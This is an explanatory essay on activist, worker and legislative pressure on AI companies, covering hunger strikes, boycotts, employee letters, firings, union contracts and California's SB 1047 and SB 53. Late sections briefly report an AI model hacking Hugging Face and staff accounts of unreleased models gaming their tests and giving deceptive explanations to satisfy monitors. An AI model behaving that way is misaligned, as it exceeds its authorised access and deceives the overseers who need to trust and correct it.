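At the start of September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop work that he said was harming society, and to help repair the damage. Days later, Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind in London. *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (Murrell, 2025) names a second London striker, Denys Sheremet.

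Reichstadter's hunger strike lasted 30 days, during which he took vitamins and electrolytes. Business Insider, The Verge and other outlets covered the strikes, but neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026).

A hunger striker has no power over a company's revenue, so the method relies on the target feeling responsible for the striker's suffering or fearing that the public will blame it. A government can hardly deny responsibility for a hunger striker in its prison, but Anthropic and DeepMind were not holding anyone, and they could reasonably expect that most customers would never hear of the protest. Reichstadter was also asking for far more than a company could grant to one person, however sympathetic its staff.

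The strikes had more effect on the movement than on the companies. Reichstadter inspired Trazzi, whose group Stop the AI Race was bringing people to protest outside Anthropic's offices within seven months, though Trazzi might have become an organiser anyway. Neither company seems to have lost users or revenue over the strikes, and the strikers had not asked anyone to stop using the companies' products.

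### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

In late February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and the government blacklisted the company. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. OpenAI's critics saw this as a betrayal, even though the department had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

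An online campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. By 2 March it claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, as reported by Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. The claim later rose to 2.5 million. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this total included anyone who had cancelled, promised to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media. Even if every one of them had left, they would have been a small part of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users:

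2.5 million ÷ 900 million ≈ 0.3%

Independent data show that some people did leave. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. On 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app were 295% higher than the day before, compared with a normal daily change of about 9%. New downloads fell by 13% that day and by a further 5% the next, which left them about 17% below their level on 27 February.

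IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* calls this an unprecedented exodus, but percentages cannot show how large it was without the number of people who uninstalled the app on an ordinary day. The effect on OpenAI's revenue is also unknown, because some people who deleted the app may have kept paying for a subscription and others may never have paid.

The effect may have lasted beyond the first week. FeedBagel's *"QuitGPT" Boycott Movement Gains Momentum as Users Protest OpenAI's Military Deal* summarizes another report, which found that ChatGPT uninstalls were up 132% year over year in April and 413% in May, while its growth slowed. These figures are weak evidence of the boycott's effect, because ChatGPT probably had more users to lose than in 2025, and some of those who left may have preferred a competitor's product.

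Anthropic benefited, and its Claude app overtook ChatGPT as the top app in the United States. Claude's downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and by another 51% the next day, so Anthropic's refusal was probably attracting people before the boycott of OpenAI had properly begun.

The boycott changed consumers' behaviour more visibly than most of those King studied, and the timing makes it unlikely that the first surge in uninstalls would have happened anyway. But OpenAI kept the contract. The boycott achieved even less for campaigners who want all frontier development to slow down, because many people who left one frontier developer signed up with another. It was better suited to rewarding a company for refusing a particular use of its models, since customers had a convenient alternative.

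### Disruption, threats and violence

Members of Stop AI have repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Police arrested three of them, including Reichstadter, at a blockade in February 2025. The defendants used their trial for publicity. At a public event that November, someone from the public defender's office handed Sam Altman a subpoena on stage to appear in court. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the same entrance, apparently the first person jailed for direct action against AI.

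On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat. Stop AI alleged that one of its senior members had talked of renouncing nonviolence and had assaulted a colleague who stopped him from buying weapons. The group condemned his behaviour and warned the police and AI companies that he might be dangerous, but no attack followed.

PauseAI's American branch announced that it had never worked with Stop AI. But as Transformer points out, PauseAI had co-organised a protest with the same man the year before. That gave critics an easy way to link the two groups, even though PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

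Others have since used violence. In April 2026 one person attacked Altman's house, and another fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for data centres. In September vandals damaged Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University, told the Guardian that more people could turn to violence if governments do not respond to demands for accountability and democratic control of AI.

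In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg tested the radical flank effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. One experiment was about animal rights and the other about climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of a second group in the same movement varied between participants.

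Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property. The comparison made the moderates seem less extreme, so participants identified with them more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

*Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, a 2018 experiment by the same three researchers, is less encouraging for campaigners. About 800 people read accounts of clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. When the anti-racists used violence, participants supported them less and the white nationalists more. So violence can reduce support for a group and increase support for its opponents, even when those opponents are widely despised.

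The two findings are compatible because a violent group can harm itself while making a peaceful one look reasonable, as long as the public can tell them apart. Participants in the 2022 experiments could do this because the researchers had described two separate groups, but people who follow the news may not be able to. After Transformer published its guide, readers from PauseAI complained about the label "anti-AI", saying that most of their members liked technology and objected only to AGI. If even a specialist newsletter had to clarify the point, a casual reader is unlikely to know which group organises lawful marches and which one blocks doors.

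PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the Guardian that direct action is "extremely counterproductive" because AI companies can call the activists criminals and turn the public against the whole movement. Pull the Plug disagrees. In September, one of its members climbed on a chair at a London conference and warned that the people in charge of AI might be leading everyone into disaster. The Washington Post covered her speech, and a video of it got 153,000 likes on Instagram. The experiments on violence provide little evidence about interruptions like hers, which harmed nobody.

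There is little evidence on how the attacks of April 2026 affected public opinion. PauseAI recruited faster in August and September than before, so the attacks did not stop the movement from growing, though it might have grown faster without them. Neither experiment measured how companies or legislators respond. A chief executive who has been attacked at home may become less willing to meet even peaceful critics, whatever the public thinks of them.

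### Companies as targets or as a stage

The groups also differ over whether a company can be persuaded to slow down. Reichstadter addressed Anthropic's staff as people who could choose to stop. At the September march in San Francisco, protesters urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs. ControlAI focuses on legislators instead.

PauseAI's protests against AI companies are partly aimed at governments. At the February march it demanded that chief executives publicly support a pause, which it described as a first step towards binding international regulation. Such a statement would give campaigners something to show governments. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes members meeting their representatives in the European Parliament about extending the law to models that companies use internally. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher who joined the July march, told the San Francisco Chronicle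 that demonstrations alone might not be enough, but could prompt people to contact their elected representatives.

Competition among developers is the best reason to use protests at companies to put pressure on governments, because only governments could require every developer to stop. But governments have been slow to act, and marching to a parliament does not guarantee a response either. Transformer notes that earlier movements on climate and the economy also demanded citizens' assemblies and rarely made much progress.

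Some demands are better suited to a single company. PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind for releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without honouring earlier commitments, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. A company can keep a promise about testing without losing the market to its rivals, and breaking that promise can damage its reputation. King's research suggests that this kind of campaign is more likely to succeed than a demand to stop developing AI, provided that journalists cover it.

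In March 2026 Stop the AI Race asked each company to promise publicly to pause on certain conditions. Some executives have come close to making that promise. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already said he supported a pause in principle, according to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*. By September Anthropic was willing to slow down if the whole industry did.

That summer's incidents explain this better than the marches do. Protesters may have made restraint a more familiar idea among employees, many of whom walked past them. But a promise to stop if everyone else stops has no effect until everyone else agrees, so companies could make it without giving up much. Campaigners then needed governments to make the promise effective.

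### Whether safety and ethics campaigners can march together

Critics of AI have often belonged to one of two camps. Safety campaigners worry mainly about catastrophes, including human extinction. Ethics campaigners worry about harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, surveillance and the use of artists' work without permission. Some ethics campaigners think talk of extinction distracts from these harms and makes AI companies' products sound more powerful than they are.

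PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised the February march partly to bring the camps together. Fournes told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI development should slow down. Other speakers discussed extinction, autonomous weapons and the power of large technology companies. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because they feared AI was copying their work and would replace them. PauseAI UK considered the march a great success for coalition building.

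The blogger sayyesdono, who joined the march, complained in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* that speakers had hyped AI as a transformative technology. The blogger also called their warnings about AGI the worst possible basis for a popular front. To someone who believes that companies exaggerate what AI can do in order to sell it, a speaker who says it may soon overpower humanity is helping those companies advertise.

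The camps were less distinct by the autumn. Pull the Plug had begun by focusing on existing harms, yet the Guardian met a 28-year-old bartender who had joined because she feared a catastrophe. Lurken told Transformer that there were good points on both sides and that campaigners did not have to choose. One concern both camps can share is autonomous weapons, which research by Social Change Lab found to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Even so, the marchers Transformer asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that week had not been following it.

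A wider coalition could bring in far more people. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) lists PauseAI and Pull the Plug alongside the Together Alliance, which says its members represent more than 7 million people, including teachers, care workers and firefighters. Most of them have presumably never seen themselves as AI campaigners, and they are more likely to march about their jobs than about AGI. King and Soule's results suggest that investors would also take a protest about jobs more seriously than one about AGI.

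So far, the alliance's members have only had to agree on slowing AI development. Staying united will be harder if a government offers part of what they want. Under Trazzi's proposal, for example, companies would stop training more powerful models, but people could keep using existing ones. A safety campaigner could call that a historic victory, but an illustrator would still be competing with a model trained on her drawings. She would have little reason to keep marching unless the coalition also demanded that the company pay her.

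## Pressure from workers inside and outside AI companies

Employees have more leverage over an AI company than outside protesters do, because a frontier developer can ignore 200 marchers much more easily than it can replace 200 researchers. Employees have used this leverage to end a military contract and to save a chief executive's job, and in 2026 more than 1,100 of them asked the US government for a way to slow AI development. In industries that use AI, some unions have won terms that an arbitrator can enforce.

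### Why technical staff have leverage, and what limits it

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disagreed with what a company did, because researchers were in short supply. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) examined how far this was true. Each side's bargaining power depends on how much harm it can do by refusing to agree and how much harm it can bear.

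By that standard AI staff were strong. Their employers relied on skills that few people had, and the companies' products needed constant maintenance, so managers could not just wait for a dispute to end. Many of the companies also sold to ordinary consumers, which made bad publicity more damaging. Staff also seemed willing to leave. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally.

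But few of them belonged to a union, and many had signed confidentiality agreements that restricted what they could say in public, even after they left. Pay can also deter employees from speaking out. They usually receive part of it in shares that they forfeit if they leave early, and a successful campaign to slow the company could make their remaining shares worth less. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in 2024, gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Anthropic's stock market listing could make it easier for employees to resign by letting them sell their shares, but those who keep their shares could lose money if the company slows down.

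Foreign staff also risk losing their right to stay in the country. Someone on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, usually has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave.

Belfield also expected universities to train many more AI specialists, which would weaken employees' bargaining power if demand did not keep up. The greater threat to that power now is that AI will do the work. Belfield assumed that a laboratory could not run on a skeleton crew. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated development at Anthropic, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. If models take over most of the research, a company could keep operating during a strike, so employees who want to use their leverage would have reason to use it soon. Their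 knowledge of unreleased models should stay valuable for longer, since outsiders have few other ways to learn about them.

### Google and Project Maven

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April, rising later to more than 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI Principles that ruled out building weapons, as well as surveillance tools that violated international norms. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

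Google would probably have renewed the contract without the protest. Leaked emails showed that managers had expected the work to grow, and the company changed course within three months of the news becoming public. Fewer than one in twenty of its about 85,000 employees had signed, but that was enough because the contract was small by Google's standards and some of the people objecting were hard to replace. Waging Nonviolence attributes the reversal to employee walkouts over Maven, but Belfield links the year's main walkout, by 20,000 people that November, to sexual harassment.

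After the protest, the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. The protest also left unsettled how Google would choose its projects. In August 2018 employees had to organise again when they learned that Google was secretly developing a censored search engine for China. Two of them complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", meaning that staff could not be the only check on every new project.

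On 4 February 2025, Google deleted from its AI Principles the list of uses it had promised to avoid. Hassabis co-wrote the explanation, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. The commitment the employees had won was voluntary, so Google could withdraw it without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

Belfield described employees as holding a veto over military AI, because the government and the companies' managers could not expand it without people to build it. The veto only worked if workers across most of the industry refused. Once some companies were willing to do military work, the government could go to them, and managers elsewhere had to explain why a rival was getting the business. Managers have also become more willing to punish protest. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 people, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel. Reis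 (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, finds that worker resistance to military contracts seems to have declined in recent years.

Worker pressure revived in February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own companies to hold to Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The letter dealt with the problem of replacement better than the Maven letter had, because it tried to stop the government from turning to a rival. OpenAI still signed its own deal that week, though concern about staff may have been one reason the deal included limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal in March, but OpenAI kept the contract.

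### The letter that restored Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Gizmodo (2024) puts the number of signatures at 738 of 770 employees, or about 96%, though a copy obtained by the New York Times had 702. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped lead the effort to remove Altman, also signed. Within a week Altman had returned and most of the directors who removed him had left the board.

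The employees' threat to leave worked because they had little to lose by carrying it out. Microsoft had offered them jobs, while OpenAI would have been left with almost no staff. Many of them also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employee shares depended on the company surviving. Investors also pressed the board to bring Altman back, but they could not have taken away the company's staff. Without the employees' letter, the directors would have had a much better chance of keeping him out.

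The outcome weakened a check on the company. OpenAI's board controlled it on behalf of a nonprofit, and the directors had a duty to put the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit. According to Transformer, several employees known for their concern about safety did not appear to have signed, including Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control future AI systems. Both had resigned by the following May, and OpenAI closed Leike's team. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on the risks was appropriate to publish.

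### Resignations and confidentiality

An employee who objects to a company's conduct can stay and argue, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice", or leave, which he called "exit". People who leave attract attention and can speak more freely, but they lose their influence over what the company does next. Transformer reported that only three of the ten people credited with substantive work on an OpenAI safety grants programme announced in December 2023 were still at the company the following May. Those who stayed had fewer allies in later arguments.

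OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from criticising the company, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing their shares. After journalists exposed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. In June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about the confidentiality agreements that still kept them from voicing concerns, as described in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They asked companies to allow criticism and to provide an anonymous way to report risks to their boards and regulators.

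In 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune reports that the brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots, and that several of the 12 also signed an open letter opposing its plan to restructure. When OpenAI restructured that October, the nonprofit kept formal control. It is hard to estimate how much the former employees contributed to this outcome, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to insist on it and were also hearing from charities and from Musk.

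California's SB 53 enacted part of what the 2024 letter had asked for. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers in the state from retaliating against staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist instead.

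### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier developers published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

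The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the wording because people could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI was or when to act. Some signatories added comments that show how much they disagreed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity could survive only by coordinating to slow the race.

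OpenAI and Anthropic both issued statements supporting the employees' letter. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). The statements committed neither company to anything, since the letter's request was addressed to the government. Altman said in an interview on the day of the letter that the industry might have to pace development, so OpenAI's leaders may already have held this view.

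The US government does not appear to have answered the letter directly. The White House Accord, two months later, included no way of slowing the whole industry. By November some legislators were closer to the letter's concerns. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act had a new category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves, and that California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns. The summer's incidents and the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections probably contributed more to this shift than the letter. But the letter made it harder for politicians to dismiss the worry as an outsider's. It also gave the industry a milder word than "pause", and Dario Amodei, who had signed the letter, used the milder word in the title of his September essay.

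### Resignation and dismissal in autumn 2026

*One exit after another* (Tech Brew, 2026) recounts how several senior employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publicly resigned in a single week in February. Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, caused more alarm when he left Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and he wrote in a post, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Indulgexpress).

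Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He still thought its efforts were sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Anthropic researcher leaves over fears of 'uncontrollable' AI"), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

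Coxon accepted that his departure alone would not slow the race. Amodei's essay appeared four days later, but Amodei had already signed the July letter and OpenAI's managers had been discussing pacing for weeks, so the resignation can have affected little more than the timing. Its effect was clearer outside the companies, where sign-ups to PauseAI jumped. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes that Coxon pledged in November to donate his Anthropic equity, which makes it harder to accuse him of speaking for money.

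Employees who stay and object can lose their jobs. On 8 October three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, announced that OpenAI had fired them the previous week. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI had told him he was fired for his communication with METR, but had given no details. He said he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In a letter to the company's safety committees, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the three wrote that they feared the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues.

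OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It denied that raising safety concerns had anything to do with the firings. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not specify the breach. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, considers the reasons weak and probably a pretext, because OpenAI gave each person a different one in simultaneous meetings. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the firings began with a leak investigation.

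Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if OpenAI had a good reason for the firings, keeping it private leaves other employees unsure which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired. Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the firings to withdraw from METR, but OpenAI instead signed an agreement with METR on 16 November.

Staff have since spoken anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources described models that learn to game their tests and give deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The two companies employ thousands of people, so two dozen sources cannot show how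 common either view is.

Worried staff may well have contributed to Anthropic's decision, announced six days later, to hold back new frontier models, though the company gave a different reason. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees.

### Union contracts on AI

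The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. The contract it won did not ban AI, but it limited what studios could do with it:

- AI cannot count as a writer, and its output cannot count as source material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay.
- A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, though a writer may use it with the studio's consent.
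- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- The guild kept the right to argue that using writers' work to train AI breaks the contract or the law.

If a studio breaks these terms, the guild can take it to arbitration, and a court can enforce the decision. Google's employees had no such remedy when the company rewrote its principles. But violations can be hard to detect, because a writer may not be able to tell that a draft was generated by AI. The 2023 contract also ran only until 1 May 2026, so every few years the guild has to bargain again with studios that may by then need fewer writers.

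Journalists have tested whether union contract terms on AI can be enforced. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that the news organisation Politico had broken its union contract by introducing AI tools without the notice and human oversight it had agreed to.

Actors also struck in 2023, after studios suggested scanning their likenesses for permanent reuse. They won a contract requiring studios to get their consent and pay them when creating a digital replica. A contract for video game performers, which ended another strike in 2025, also lets performers suspend their consent during a future strike. Without that right, a company could use the technology under negotiation to weaken the strike, by generating new dialogue in the strikers' voices. AI researchers have no similar protection.

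In autumn 2026, Microsoft workers wrote to management asking for a say in how the company builds and uses AI, and for it to stop tying rewards and reprimands to employees' use of AI, according to Livemint's *Microsoft buyouts*. Screenwriters had already won a contractual right to refuse AI, but Microsoft's workers had no such contract and could only ask. While their letter was circulating, the company offered buyouts to about 66,000 staff. A threat to resign would have given the workers little leverage, because the company already wanted fewer of them.

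Union contracts bind only the employers that sign them, and those are mostly companies that use AI rather than develop it. The contract that ended the writers' strike did not require OpenAI to change how it trains its models. To win such a requirement, employees of a frontier developer would need to bargain collectively with their own employer, and few of them have shown interest in forming a union.

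### Whom employees speak for

The Maven letter was civic pressure, because employees without management authority threatened something Google needed. The 2023 OpenAI letter used the same kind of leverage, but on behalf of an executive. "Pacing the Frontier" is closer to elite-led reform. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it alongside junior staff, two nonprofits helped organise it, and the US government faced no penalty for ignoring it.

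Reis argues that workers should act as a check on AI companies because governments often gain more from relying on powerful companies than from restraining them. But AI researchers are a small, well-paid group whom the public did not choose. When Google's staff objected to Maven, they obstructed an elected government's programme. They could answer that they were only refusing to do the work themselves and that the government could still hire someone else, as it did. OpenAI's staff had a weaker case in 2023. Their letter threatening to resign brought down a board that was supposed to protect people outside the company. Those people had no say in the matter, and many of the signatories stood to gain financially.

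Union members have a clearer mandate. Screenwriters approved their 2023 contract with 99% of the vote, and it mainly governs their own work. But they were not bargaining for audiences or writers outside the guild.

Employees who disclose a danger leave the decision to others, so they do not need a mandate in the same way. They can still do harm, for example by revealing a security flaw that attackers could exploit, so a confidential report to a regulator is often easier to defend than a public post. The hearings that Casar wants would let employees give evidence and elected representatives decide how to respond. Few employees are likely to testify openly if they think their employer can fire them without giving a reason.

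## Influence over AI laws and regulators

A law can bind every frontier developer that does business in a state or country, including those with no union and few worried staff. Campaigners and companies compete to influence such laws at five stages: officials decide to deal with a problem, someone drafts a rule, legislators vote on it, a governor or president signs it, and an agency or court enforces it. A company that loses the vote can still get the bill vetoed or delayed.

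| Stage | What civil society supplies | What industry supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Evidence of harm, testimony from people affected | Briefings, research funding, company safety policies as a model |
| Drafting | Bill text, legal analysis | Technical detail, amendments, cost estimates |
| Vote | Constituents' calls, letters from allied officials | Lobbyists, campaign money, warnings about lost investment |
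| Signature | Open letters, endorsements | Requests for a veto |
| Enforcement | Complaints, monitoring, lawsuits | Compliance documents, requests for delay, lawsuits against the rule |

Many groups cannot afford to take part. In a survey of civil society organisations for CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, only 17% said they tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. About a third wanted to, and nearly half did no such work. Secrecy was another obstacle, as 45% complained that organisations did not disclose when or how they used AI. Disha Verma, who works on technology policy in India, told CIVICUS that funders pay generously for work on AI guardrails but not for research asking whether the police should use AI at all.

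### Regulatory capture

Companies have far more resources than civic groups. In 2023, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington and accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports both figures and examines how such influence could lead to regulatory capture.

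Under one definition, a policy counts as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. This excludes harmful laws that officials wrote without industry influence and good laws that companies lobbied for heavily.

The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and other nonprofits, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed interviewees a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

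| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would help China win an arms race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs, which also depend on companies for computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting company engineers as the only people who understand AI |
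| Media capture | 7 | Paying for articles and hosting events with news organisations |

Agenda-setting can be hard to distinguish from responsible behaviour. Some interviewees worried that legislators would copy the companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, instead of asking what the public needed. But a legislator who knows little about AI needs a starting point, and Wei and colleagues accept that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

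Most interviewees worried more about weak or absent rules than about large companies using strict rules to keep out smaller rivals, which is often what people mean when they accuse AI companies of capture. Only three discussed the use of rules to affect competition, and one of them thought such barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees also thought that companies had not yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

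The counts show which channels experts had noticed, but not which ones changed a law. The sample was small and not random, and many interviewees worked for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention. Capture is also hard to prove when people disagree about what the public interest is. Interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews.

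### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

Campaign groups helped start California's Senate Bill 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 with three outside sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is a group that proposes a bill, often helps to write it and then lobbies for it.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have taken them to court if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

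AI companies responded to the bill in different ways. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that many in Silicon Valley strongly opposed it, including OpenAI, which argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Anthropic asked for changes instead. In August, Wiener removed a proposed new agency from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

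California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote, but they had not overridden any governor in more than 40 years. Opponents who had lost in both chambers therefore needed to persuade only the governor.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

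His first objection is reasonable, but it cannot fully explain the veto, because a year later he signed a bill that applied to models above the same 10^26 threshold. That bill was much less demanding than SB 1047, which suggests he was more concerned about the burden on companies than about which models the law covered.

### The expert group and SB 53

Newsom promised in his veto message to work with experts on legislation. He enlisted Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. In their final report, in June 2025, they recommended that developers disclose more about safety and report serious incidents. They also recommended protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess models.

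The group's membership gave campaigners some reason to be suspicious. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, and her start-up had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that fought the bill. However, the report recommended more oversight than US law then required. It also gave Newsom a way to sign a bill on frontier models without seeming to reverse his veto.

Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to include some of the report's recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, and Newsom signed it three weeks later, exactly a year after his veto.

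| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developer writes it, follows it and sends it to the attorney general | Large developer publishes it and follows it |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Report of a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
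| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million |

The fines differ greatly. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the least expensive that SB 1047 covered, the largest fine for a first violation would have been:

0.10 × $100 million = $10 million

SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. That is about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation.

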